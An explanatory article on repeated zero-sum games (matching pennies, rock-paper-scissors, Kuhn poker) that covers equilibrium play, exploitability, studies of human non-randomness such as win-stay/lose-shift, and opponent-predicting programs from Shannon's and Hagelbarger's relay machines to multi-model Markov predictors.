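# Algorithms that exploit predictable human play in repeated games

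## Repeated zero-sum games and the cost of being predictable

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, and each sees what the other has done so far. An opponent can therefore learn a player's habits and exploit them. Since the 1950s, researchers have built machines and programs that do this to people by estimating a person's next move from earlier ones, then choosing the best response to that estimate. The usual setting is a zero-sum game, in which one side wins whatever the other loses. The players can't both do better by cooperating, so a program gains directly from predicting its opponent well.

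A player in a two-player zero-sum game can also ignore the opponent's habits and use a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. The poker program Libratus defeated top professionals by approximating such a strategy.

### Three games

Matching pennies is the smallest example. Alice and Bob each show one side of a penny at the same time. If the coins match, Alice wins Bob's penny; if they differ, Bob wins hers. Neither heads nor tails is better in itself, so the only useful information is what the other player will choose. If Alice could guess Bob's choice correctly 60% of the time, she would win 60% of the rounds and lose 40%, for an average profit of 0.2 pennies a round.

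Rock-paper-scissors adds a third move and the possibility of a tie. Paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. The winner of a round gains 1 point, the loser drops 1 point, and a tie leaves both scores unchanged.

McCracken and Bowling (2004) point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that the game is a good test bed for programs that predict opponents, because its rules are simple and it involves no luck of the deal.

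Two-player poker is also zero-sum, since one player wins what the other loses, but it adds hidden cards and a sequence of decisions. The mathematician Kuhn devised a simple version with three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King. In Kuhn poker each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player either bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls (matches the bet, and the higher card takes the pot) or folds (gives up the pot). After a pass, the second player can also pass, and the higher card wins, or can bet, and the first player must call or fold. Bluffing is worthwhile even in this small game, because opponents won't call someone who bets only with a King. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points in heads-up limit Texas hold'em (two players, fixed bet sizes), the smallest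 poker game that people play seriously.

### What equilibrium play guarantees

A mixed strategy picks moves at random with set probabilities. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

In *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) explain how Alice might arrive at her half of the equilibrium. Suppose she shows tails with probability *p*. If *p* is below one half, Bob can show tails every time and earn an average of 1 − 2*p* a round. If *p* is above one half, he can show heads every time and earn an average of 2*p* − 1. If *p* is exactly one half, he earns nothing on average whichever side he shows. Bob can reason the same way about his own coin, so both end up showing heads and tails with equal probability.

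The general result is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. Write $u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ for player *i*'s average payoff when *i* plays strategy $\sigma_i$ and the opponent plays $\sigma_{-i}$. Then in any finite two-player zero-sum game

$$\max_{\sigma_i} \min_{\sigma_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) = \min_{\sigma_{-i}} \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

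On the left, player *i* commits to a strategy and the opponent, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first and player *i* replies. By the theorem, replying gives no advantage, so a player who chooses the right probabilities can announce them in advance without lowering their guaranteed payoff.

The number on both sides is the value of the game, $v_i$, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. It is 0 in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, but not in every game. Kuhn poker has a value of −1/18 chip per hand for the first player, who acts with less information. In heads-up limit hold'em the dealer has an advantage, which Bowling and colleagues put between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game (thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a forced opening bet). Players take turns as dealer, so the advantage evens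 out over a match.

How far a strategy falls short of the guarantee is its exploitability. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, write it as

$$\mathrm{exp}(\sigma_i) = v_i - \min_{\sigma_{-i}} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}),$$

or in words, how much more than the value of the game a perfect opponent could win from the strategy. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has exploitability zero.

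Note what kind of opponent the minimum covers. It includes one who knows the strategy completely, down to the last decimal of each probability. Suppose a player picks rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Whatever the opponent throws will then win a third of the time, tie a third of the time and lose a third of the time, for an average of 0. If the opponent mixes moves, or chooses them with an elaborate model of the player's psychology, the result is an average of zeros, which is still zero. (The guarantee concerns averages. Anyone can lose ten rounds in a row to bad luck.)

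All of this assumes that the opponent can't predict the random draws themselves. Budinich (2011) observes in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that equilibrium play over *n* rounds of matching pennies takes *n* random bits, one coin toss per round. A player with fewer tosses than rounds has to stretch them with some formula, which an opponent with unlimited computing power could work out. Against opponents with realistic computing power, the stretching can succeed if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient program can win, on average, against any efficient player who uses fewer random bits than there are rounds, according to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). In practice, a good random number generator solves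 this problem for a computer, but a person choosing moves in their head doesn't have one.

### An opponent who likes rock

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The average payoffs against this opponent are:

- rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) = 0
- paper: ½ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25
- scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

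The best response to the half-rock strategy is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.25 a round. Because the value of the game is 0, the strategy's exploitability is also 0.25.

But always playing paper is even more exploitable. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the paper player loses 1 per round, so the strategy's exploitability is 1, four times that of the half-rock strategy it was exploiting. Each of those losses cancels the average profit from four rounds against the half-rock opponent. Uniform random play earns an average of 0 both before and after the switch.

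The weakness in this example is a skewed frequency, which a tally of past moves will reveal. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a similar opponent, who plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. Those counts can be read as estimates of the opponent's probabilities, but they omit the order of the moves. A player who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order uses each move a third of the time, so the tally looks like equilibrium play, even though an opponent who notices the order can win every round from then on.

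So equilibrium in a repeated game requires each of the three moves to have probability one third *given everything that has happened so far*. A player whose choices follow a sequential pattern breaks this condition even if they play each move exactly one third of the time overall.

Sequential habits can be much harder to spot than a three-step cycle. If Bob alternates heads and tails, Alice will find equal numbers of each, but she only has to count pairs to see that heads never follows heads. Pavlovic and colleagues give an example that is harder to detect, in which a player writes out the whole numbers in binary, one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), and uses the digits as moves. In the long run, every block of digits of a given length turns up as often as it would in fair coin tosses, so counting blocks of any fixed length doesn't reveal the pattern, yet a one-line program can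 print the next move. Bob could also toss a fair coin on even rounds and alternate on odd ones. An opponent who spotted this would win all the odd rounds and break even on the rest, for an average gain of half a penny a round.

Randomizing one's own moves takes only a coin, but recognizing that an opponent's moves are not random can therefore be arbitrarily hard, because there is always another kind of pattern to test for. A program that predicts people can detect only the patterns its designers gave it the means to represent.

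### Why equilibrium ties in one game and wins in another

Uniform play, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who plays rock every time. Equilibrium play can do better in poker. Brown and Sandholm (2019), describing their six-player poker program Pluribus, note that in more complex two-player zero-sum games, an opponent may find it hard even to tie with an equilibrium strategy, and will lose to it on average by choosing badly.

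The difference depends on what kind of error the game allows. Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, distinguishes actions that are clearly bad from actions that are fine individually but played in the wrong proportions, which makes a player predictable. Rock-paper-scissors has no bad actions, and all three moves do equally well against uniform play, so no move the opponent makes against it is a mistake.

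Kuhn poker has both sorts of error, and it is small enough to calculate how many chips each one loses. One of the first player's equilibrium strategies bets every King, bluffs with a third of the Jacks, and calls with two thirds of the Queens after passing. Suppose the second player also plays an equilibrium strategy, except that they call every bet with a Jack. Calling with a Jack is a dominated action, which means it never does better than the alternative and sometimes does worse. A Jack can't win a showdown, so the call loses an extra chip. The first player holds the King and the second the Jack in one deal out of six, so the first player's average rises from −1/18 to −1/18 + 1/6 = +1/9 chip a hand, without paying any attention to how the opponent plays.

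Now suppose the second player stops calling with Jacks but folds every Queen to a bet, where equilibrium play would call one time in three. A first player who knew this could again earn +1/9 a hand by betting every Jack and passing at first with every King. But the equilibrium strategy still earns exactly −1/18, because its bluffs succeed more often, its Kings win less, and the two effects cancel. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, state the general result that if neither player uses dominated strategies and either one plays an equilibrium strategy, the first player loses 1/18 a hand on average, however far the other player's betting and calling frequencies are from equilibrium.

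Equilibrium play thus profits from some mistakes but not others. Jeary and Turrini, following earlier work by Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, distinguish the two using the idea of a gift. An opponent's strategy is a gift if there is some equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. Calling with a Jack is a gift, but folding too many Queens is not, and rock-paper-scissors has no gifts.

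Players still give gifts in bigger poker games, even though Ganzfried shows that dominated actions become very rare there. Bowling and colleagues computed Cepheus, a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em with an exploitability of only 0.986 mbb/game, and let visitors to a website play against it. Cepheus won about 170 mbb/game over some 3.6 million hands. That figure is somewhat inflated because most visitors quit before finishing a single 100-hand match. The researchers therefore took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and scored them on the other half. Cepheus won 225 mbb/game from the weakest fifth and 87 from the strongest fifth. A professional would commonly hope to win 50 from a weaker opponent.

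The same researchers also ran Cepheus against older poker programs, and the results show the limits of equilibrium play. A perfect opponent could have won about 441 mbb/game from a 2009 program called Hyperborean. Cepheus won 19, less than 5% of that, presumably because so many of Hyperborean's errors were like the folded Queen.

### Profit now, exposure later

Exploitation means departing from equilibrium to earn more from a particular opponent's mistakes or habits. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measure the potential profit as the best-response gain, $\max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{\text{opp}}) - v_i$, which is the most that anyone could earn above the value of the game against this opponent. The gain is 0.25 a round against the half-rock player and 1/6 of a chip a hand against the player who folds Queens. Equilibrium play earns none of this gain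 in either case.

Playing at random can be a serious handicap when some opponents are weak. McCracken and Bowling reran a rock-paper-scissors programming competition in which 24 programs tried to model their opponents and one played at random. The random player came 20th out of 25. It tied on average with every opponent, while most of the other programs beat the weak entrants.

A player who exploits an opponent becomes predictable too. McCracken and Bowling give the example of fictitious play, a classic method that counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to their frequencies. An opponent who knows the method can keep the same count, predict the next move and beat it. Taking advantage of the moves a player makes to exploit others is called counter-exploitation. It requires a good guess about the exploiter's current model of its opponent, but not better play in general.

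In rock-paper-scissors, any departure from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's habit leaves the exploiter open to exploitation too, although small departures risk less than large ones and some earn more profit per unit of risk. The opponent may even have faked the habit. Suppose the opponent deliberately plays rock half the time for 100 rounds, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an exploiter who always plays paper, the opponent loses 25 points on average, but can win them back by playing scissors for the next 25 rounds if the exploiter doesn't adjust. Whether the exploiter comes out ahead depends on how quickly they notice the change.

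## The patterns in human play

### Trying to be random

People who try to choose at random in their heads make consistent mistakes. When they make up a series of coin tosses, they often include equal numbers of heads and tails, but they switch between them too often and produce too few runs (unbroken stretches of the same side). Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, summarize this research and quote a 1992 paper by Rapoport and Budescu, who thought psychologists agreed on few cognitive biases as much as this one. A fair coin changes sides half the time. If Bob changes sides 60% of the time in matching pennies, Alice can win 60% of the rounds by betting on a change every time.

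Training can remove some of the bias. Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly"?*, asked students to type random sequences of two numbers. At first, every student's sequences differed significantly from random. After feedback on 5 or 10 statistical measures, the students learned to produce sequences that were indistinguishable from a computer's random numbers on those measures, though they might still have differed on others. Players in a game get much poorer feedback, since they see their wins and losses but nobody tells them that they alternate too often.

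It is less clear whether competition helps. Brockbank and Vul cite Rapoport and Budescu's 1992 study and its 1994 sequel as evidence that people choose more randomly in matching pennies than when they generate sequences alone. However, the sequel, *Subjective randomization in one‐and two‐person games* (Budescu and Rapoport, 1994), reports similar deviations from randomness in both types of game, although players seemed to think differently in each. Having an opponent may therefore reduce the bias, but it does not eliminate it.

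### How often people choose each move

The simplest habit in rock-paper-scissors is to favour one move. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, and a computer drew new pairs within the group every round. Students earned 1 point for a tie, none for a loss, and between 1.1 and 100 for a win, depending on the group. They received cash in proportion to their points. On average they played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%.

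Other experiments have found a similar lean towards rock, though not reliably. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), 31 undergraduates each played 225 rounds against a computer that used the three moves equally often in a random order. They played rock 35.6% of the time, which was not statistically significantly more than a third. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 31 pairs of people played 480 rounds per pair. Rock was the favourite move of 52% of the players, and scissors of 15%. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* notes that results differ between studies on whether people favour rock.

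Individuals differed much more than these averages do. In the groups where a win paid 2 points, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one, one student played rock 14% of the time and another 60%, according to a table in the study's preprint (2014). If every student had chosen moves uniformly at random, their shares of rock over 300 rounds would have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 7 percentage points, so some students did favour or avoid rock.

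Researchers have also tested players individually. Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, analysed play on Roshambull, a Facebook game whose users competed for prestige points in best-of-three matches. They rejected equal mixing for 18% of the 7,758 players with at least 100 usable matches each. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* applies the same kind of test to 500 people who each played 50 rounds against a computer, and rejects equal mixing for only 7.2%, barely more than the 5% expected by chance if everyone mixed equally. The short sequences probably explain part of the difference, because a modest preference is hard to detect in 50 rounds.

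### Win-stay/lose-shift

The order of people's moves reveals more than how often they play each one. In the same data on 500 people, a test that counts runs of the same move found significant departures from random order in 42%. A random player who uses each move equally often produces about 34 runs in 50 rounds, and the test flags anyone with fewer than 28 or more than 40. The test is not very sensitive, since someone who changed moves 75% of the time, instead of a random player's 67%, would average about 38 runs and usually pass. When *Nonparametric Strategy Test* combines the frequency and runs tests, using a stricter threshold for each, 61% of the people pass both. The paper concludes that these people were following the equilibrium strategy, but they may have had habits that the tests didn't detect in 50 rounds.

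The best-known sequential habit is win-stay/lose-shift, which means repeating a move after it wins and changing it after it loses. A random player repeats a move a third of the time, whatever the last result. Zhou (2016) reports in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* that the students in the groups of six repeated most often after a win, less often after a tie and least often after a loss. In the groups where a win was worth 2 points or more, losers tended to switch from rock to scissors, from scissors to paper, or from paper to rock. Dyson and colleagues call this downgrading, because the new move would have lost to the old one. Upgrading means switching to the move that would have beaten the old one.

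A player who downgrades after a loss and repeats a winning move is playing the best response to the opponent's last move. If Alice plays rock and loses to paper, downgrading takes her to scissors, which beats paper. If she plays rock and beats scissors, staying with rock would beat scissors again. We therefore can't tell from her choices after wins and losses whether she is reacting to the result or expecting her opponent to repeat. Her opponent, Bob, can exploit her either way. If he has just played paper and there was no tie, he can expect scissors next and should play rock.

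In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, these individual habits produced a slow cycle in each group's most popular move, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A cycle took 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoff for winning. The researchers measured how often players stayed, upgraded or downgraded after each kind of result, and built a model from those probabilities alone. Where a win paid 2 points, the model predicted 0.026 cycles per round and the groups averaged 0.027. A model in which players considered their own last move but not its result predicted almost no cycling. Both the model's players and the real ones used the three moves about equally often, so counting the moves would have revealed little of this pattern.

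Other studies find only half of the habit, or find it in only some players. The undergraduates who faced a random computer tended to switch after losses and ties, but their tendency to stay after wins was not significant. They had little reason to avoid habits against a random opponent. In *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies*, Forder and Dyson (2016) changed how much wins and losses were worth, which increased staying after wins but not switching after losses. They suggest that the two halves of the habit come from different mental processes, and that the reaction to losing is faster and less flexible.

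In *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021) analysed 45 pairs of players recruited online, with each pair playing 100 rounds together. Only 36 of the 90 players made choices that depended detectably on the last result. Some of those followed win-stay/lose-shift, while others changed after wins and stayed after losses. Many of the players in the 480-game matches changed moves more often than a random player would, whether they had just won or lost.

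The way an experiment pairs its players may explain some of the disagreement. In a group of six with random pairing, a player has a one in five chance of meeting the same opponent twice in a row, so the next opponent usually hasn't seen the player's last round and can't easily exploit a habit of reacting to it. Players in a fixed pair both see every round, and Zhou expected them to depart only slightly from equal probabilities after each result. But Brockbank and Vul (2020), in *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, had people play 300 rounds against the same human opponent and still found win-stay/lose-shift, along with several other regularities, some of which combined both players' earlier moves.

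### How well people exploit each other

Brockbank and Vul also found strong evidence that their players exploited one another over the 300 rounds. But the players did not use many of the regularities in each other's moves, and the researchers judged the exploitation far from optimal.

The shorter matches run by Zhang and colleagues show little sign of exploitation. After 100 rounds, the two players in a pair finished an average of 7.5 wins apart, compared with about 6.5 for two random players. The players also missed a simple opportunity. The researchers made the payoffs uneven, so that equilibrium play was a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, and let players discover the payoffs as they went along. On average, the players used the three moves about equally. Against an equal mix, playing rock every time would have earned 2.33 points a round, compared with 2 for equilibrium play.

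Roshambull made exploitation easier by showing each player a "scouting sheet" of the opponent's past moves before every match. In the first throw of a match, 47% of experienced players reacted to this information to a statistically significant degree. When the opponent's past share of scissors in first throws was one standard deviation (17.6 percentage points) higher, newcomers were 4.2 points more likely to play rock, and experienced players who had already played at least 100 games were 9.4 points more likely to do so.

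Reacting to the scouting sheet makes a player predictable to an opponent who knows what the sheet shows. Batzilis and colleagues estimated these reactions from half of their data and used them to predict moves in the other half. A player who made the best response to those predictions would win 41.7% of throws and lose 27.4%, for an average profit of 14.3 cents on a $1 bet. The average experienced player would earn 1.5 cents. The gap may be partly because Roshambull didn't show players their own records, so they would have had to remember what their opponents were looking at.

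Moerel and colleagues looked for signs of prediction in the brain. They recorded both players' electrical brain activity through 64 electrodes on the scalp and trained a program to identify moves from patterns in that activity. They gave players two seconds to decide before letting them respond, and changed which button stood for which move between blocks of games, so that the program couldn't rely on preparations for a particular finger movement. During those two seconds, the program could identify the player's own coming move and both players' previous moves better than chance, but not the opponent's coming move. This suggests that players, as a group, were not reliably predicting each other, although scalp recordings could miss weaker signs of prediction.

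When the researchers analysed the winners and losers of the 480-game matches separately, they found signs that the previous round influenced play only among the losers. They suggest that relying on past moves may have made those players less random. The evidence for a difference is weak, however, because most direct comparisons between winners and losers favoured no difference, and many matches were so close that luck may have decided who won.

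### Professional athletes

Professional athletes have far more practice than students, and more at stake. A tennis server or penalty taker picks a side to aim for, and the receiver or goalkeeper tries to guess it. Brockbank and Vul cite Walker and Wooders's study of tennis serves (2001) and Palacios-Huerta's study of penalty kicks (2003) as evidence that professionals can produce highly random sequences.

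In equilibrium, each side should succeed equally often, since otherwise the player would gain by using the better side more, and earlier choices should give no clue to the next one. Palacios-Huerta found that penalty takers met both conditions. Walker and Wooders found that tennis servers did about equally well on each side but switched sides too often for random play, the same bias that students show with imagined coin tosses. Later research has also found correlations between professionals' successive choices. The penalty takers had an easier task in one respect, because a player's kicks are usually days or weeks apart and against different goalkeepers, so the last one is less likely to influence the next.

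### When a pattern is worth money

With enough data, researchers can detect habits that are too small to matter in a single match. In the groups of six where a win was worth 2 points, the average student played rock 36% of the time, and paper and scissors 32% each. If a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, always playing paper against that average student would gain an average of 0.04 points a round. That is 12 points over 300 rounds, but the standard deviation due to luck over that many rounds is about 14 points.

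The table compares this with two larger opportunities from the same studies. The last column gives the number of rounds after which the expected profit is twice the standard deviation due to luck.

| Opponent | Average profit per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average student, 36% rock | 0.04 | about 1,700 |
| Student who played rock 60% of the time | at least 0.20 | fewer than 100 |
| Roshambull player reacting to a known scouting sheet | 0.14 | about 130 |

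Pooled data can hide profitable habits as well as reveal trivial ones. If one player stays after wins and another changes after wins, their habits cancel out in the average, even though an opponent could exploit either player. The habit of countering what a scouting sheet shows is unusual because so many players share it. A single formula for everyone earned the 14 cents, so an exploiter could use it against a stranger from the first throw. Most other habits vary from person to person, so an opponent has to discover them during the match. Profiting from them takes more rounds than the table shows, because the opponent earns little from a habit before finding it.

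## Programs that predict a person's next move

The designer of a program that learns a person's habits during a match must decide which parts of the history to record, how to store them, how to predict the next move from them, and how soon to ignore old rounds. The first machines to learn human opponents' habits this way, in the 1950s, had only a few relays for memory, and many later programs use the same approach with more memory.

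### The relay machines at Bell Labs

At Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, each built a machine to play matching pennies. The laboratories did research for the American telephone system, and Hagelbarger (1956), in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, writes that a computer that could adjust to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry, which served large numbers of people whose needs kept changing. He saw a machine that adjusted to a human opponent as a step toward such a computer.

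Both machines tried to match the person's choice. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes the machines' rules in detail. Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, sorted the recent past into eight situations by three facts: whether it had won or lost the round before last, whether it had then played the same side again or switched, and whether it had won or lost the last round. It kept a counter for each situation. If repeating its last move would have won the next round, the counter went up by one; otherwise it went down by one. The counter stopped at +3 and −3, so that a long streak early in the match couldn't outweigh recent play for long.

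SEER also stored the results of its last two rounds in each situation. It followed the counter if it had won both, followed it with a probability of 3/4 if it had won one, and played at random if it had lost both. Playing at random limited how much a person could gain by predicting its moves.

SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, according to figures cited by Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*. Random play would have won about 4,898 rounds, with a standard deviation of 49, so luck isn't a plausible explanation. But the advantage was small enough that a person would still win more than a fifth of 100-round matches.

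Shannon's 1953 machine used about half as many relays and recorded the same three facts, but from the person's side instead of its own. Shannon lists the eight resulting situations in his memo on the machine, which Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes at length. For each situation, the machine stored whether the person played the same side or a different one the last time it arose, and whether that repeated what they did the time before. If it did, the machine predicted the same behaviour again; otherwise it chose at random. The table lists the situations with an invented state of the memory partway through a match.

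| Person's result two rounds ago | Person's next choice | Result of that choice | What the person did next, the last two times | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| won | same | won | same, same | same |
| won | same | lost | different, different | different |
| won | different | won | different, same | none (random play) |
| won | different | lost | same, different | none (random play) |
| lost | same | won | same, same | same |
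| lost | same | lost | different, different | different |
| lost | different | won | same, different | none (random play) |
| lost | different | lost | same, same | same |

Suppose the person has played heads twice in a row and lost both times. The sixth row applies and predicts a change, so the machine plays tails.

In matching pennies, each of SEER's eight situations corresponds to exactly one of Shannon's. Breazu and colleagues call the shift to the person's point of view the main difference between the two machines, but in this game it only changes the labels, because one side wins whenever the other loses. If the same side won both rounds, either both players changed their choice or neither did. If each side won one, exactly one player did. The machines differed in what they stored about each situation and how quickly they discarded it. A SEER counter at +3 needed four contrary rounds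 to drop below zero, whereas two contrary choices in a row were enough to reverse a prediction in Shannon's machine.

Forgetting faster seems to have helped when the machines played each other. Their builders had argued about which was better, and eventually connected them through a third machine that acted as umpire. According to Stanford University's *Shannon's work on AI*, the match ran for a few hours while onlookers placed bets and cheered. Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45.

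Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software to check that result, and ran ten games of 200 rounds. After 50 rounds SEER led in three games, because neither program had much in its memory yet and the results were close to random. After 100 rounds Shannon's machine led in all ten, by 55.8 to 44.2 on average, and after 200 rounds it led by 112.8 to 87.2. This supports the old score, but it doesn't show which machine would have won more against people, because their habits differ from a program's.

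The evidence of how well Shannon's machine played against people is anecdotal. A South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone reports that the machine beat everyone who played it with only 16 bits of memory, two for each of the eight situations. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) adds, from Poundstone's account, that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat it.

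Shannon knew the rules, and Stanford University's page explains how to use them to beat the machine. A player behaves the same way twice in a situation, waits for the machine to predict the same again, then does the opposite. Someone who did this perfectly in all eight situations, playing same, same, different, different in each, would win every round in which the machine made a prediction and half of the rest, or 75% overall. But they would have to keep track of all eight memory cells while playing.

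Shannon contrasted two approaches to matching pennies. Von Neumann's was to mix moves at random, while a character in Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter" wins by reading his opponents. In the memo, as quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, Shannon describes the machine as "aimed more nearly at Poe's method of play than von Neumann's".

The LiteratePrograms page also contains a short modern version of the machine, which shows how much the forgetting rule matters. It uses the same eight situations but keeps a running tally for each, adding one when the person stays and subtracting one when they change, with no upper or lower limit. If a person stayed 20 times in one situation and then began to change every time, they would win the next 19 rounds in that situation because the program would keep predicting that they would stay. Shannon's machine would make one wrong prediction,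 play one round at random, and then predict the change.

### Counting what came next

A Markov model predicts the next event from the last few by counting what followed the same sequence in the past. Shannon's machine is nearly a Markov model, with eight possible histories and very short counts. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest Markov model looks only at the opponent's last move.

Suppose an opponent has made these twelve moves: scissors, rock, paper, rock, scissors, rock, paper, paper, scissors, rock, paper, rock. Twelve moves contain eleven pairs of neighbours, which the program counts:

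| Move | Then rock | Then paper | Then scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scissors** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The person's last move was rock, so the program uses the top row. Paper has followed rock three times out of four and scissors once, which gives estimated probabilities of 0 for rock, 3/4 for paper and 1/4 for scissors. Against those probabilities, scissors earns an average of 0.75, paper −0.25 and rock −0.5, so the program plays scissors.

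Here the best reply also beats the person's most likely move, but that isn't always true. If the probabilities in the row had been 40% rock, 38% scissors and 22% paper, then paper, which beats rock, would earn only 0.02 on average. Rock would earn 0.16, because it ties with rock, beats scissors and loses only to paper. A program should therefore compare the average payoffs of all its replies, not just try to beat the most likely move.

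The prediction also depends on how far back the program looks. A tally of the twelve moves has five rocks, four papers and three scissors. Rock is the most common, so the best reply is paper. A program that looks at the last two moves, paper then rock, would find one earlier case of that sequence. Scissors came next, so this program would play rock, the third different recommendation from the same twelve moves.

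The two-move program may have found a real pattern. All three times this opponent played scissors and then rock, they played paper next. The one earlier time they played paper and then rock, they played scissors next. A program with a one-move memory can't distinguish these cases. But one earlier case is very little evidence. Even the 3-to-1 count in the top row is weak evidence, since someone choosing uniformly at random would produce the same move at least three times out of four in a third of all such rows.

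Longer memories make the shortage of data worse. With three moves to choose from, a memory of *m* moves has $3^m$ possible histories, so each extra move triples the size of the table. If a match has 300 rounds and all histories are equally common, each history comes up about 100 times with a one-move memory, about 11 times with a three-move memory (27 histories), and only about once with a five-move memory (243 histories). Recording both players' moves raises the number of possible histories to $9^m$. Shannon's scheme is appealing largely because it captures how a person responds to results with only eight histories, each of which comes up about a dozen times on average in 100 rounds.

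In high school, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote a rock-paper-scissors program that played at random for about the first ten rounds, then predicted its opponent's moves with a one-move Markov model. He gave it to other people without telling them the rules and expected it to do well, since people are predictable, but it did badly. Gelman doubts that his friends outwitted it. He attributes the failure to noise, because they played too few rounds to estimate the probabilities or to show whether the program was better than chance.

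A rough calculation supports him. Ten rounds give nine pairs, or about three for each row of the table. Suppose that after each move the opponent chooses a favourite next move half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. A program that always countered this strong habit would gain an average of 0.25 points a round. With only three observations per row, though, the program would identify the favourite just 56% of the time. It would lose points on average when it guessed wrong, so its overall gain would be about 0.09 points a round. At that rate it would be less than 2 points ahead after 20 more rounds, while the standard deviation from luck would be nearly 4 points. The program would improve as its counts grew, but a short game with friends would probably end first.

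### Choosing a memory length during the match

A program can track histories of several lengths and choose among them during play, since short histories miss some patterns and long ones recur too rarely to provide enough data. The simplest way is to use the longest history for which it has evidence. Breazu and colleagues built a matching-pennies predictor of this kind to play against the two rebuilt Bell Labs machines. It records each round as one of four symbols, which show whether the opponent repeated or changed its previous choice and whether it won or lost. To make a prediction, the program finds every earlier occurrence of the most recent symbol and counts how often staying and how often changing would have won the opponent the next round. It repeats this with the last two symbols, the last three and so on, until the sequence has occurred no more than once before. It then takes the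 longest sequence with unequal counts and predicts that the opponent will make the choice that would have won more often. If all the counts are tied, it plays at random. Data-compression programs search for repeated sequences in the same way to predict the next letter of a text.

This predictor beat SEER by 112.6 to 87.4 and Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3, averaged over ten games of 200 rounds each. Against Shannon's machine, it based about a third of its predictions on the last three rounds, more than on any other length, and never found a usable sequence longer than five. Breazu and colleagues also tested it against some people. It usually won, but they chose not to publish the scores because they had so few games and the results varied so much from person to person.

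Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test on people, reported in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. (This is not the Wang who studied students in groups of six, also at Zhejiang University.) Their program runs five Markov models at once, with memories of one to five moves. In every round each model picks a move, and the program plays one of the five picks. It then scores all five models, giving each +1 if its pick would have won, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. For the next round it uses the model with the highest total over the last few rounds. The researchers call the number of rounds in that total the focus length.

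In one of their examples, the one-move model had four wins, two ties and two losses after eight rounds, for a total of 2, while the four-move model's total was 0. With a focus length of 5, the program compared only the last five rounds, in which the one-move model had scored 0 and the four-move model 3, so it switched to the four-move model. The count tables keep data from every round, so a short focus length helps the program respond quickly to a change in the opponent's play only if one of the other models already predicts the new behaviour.

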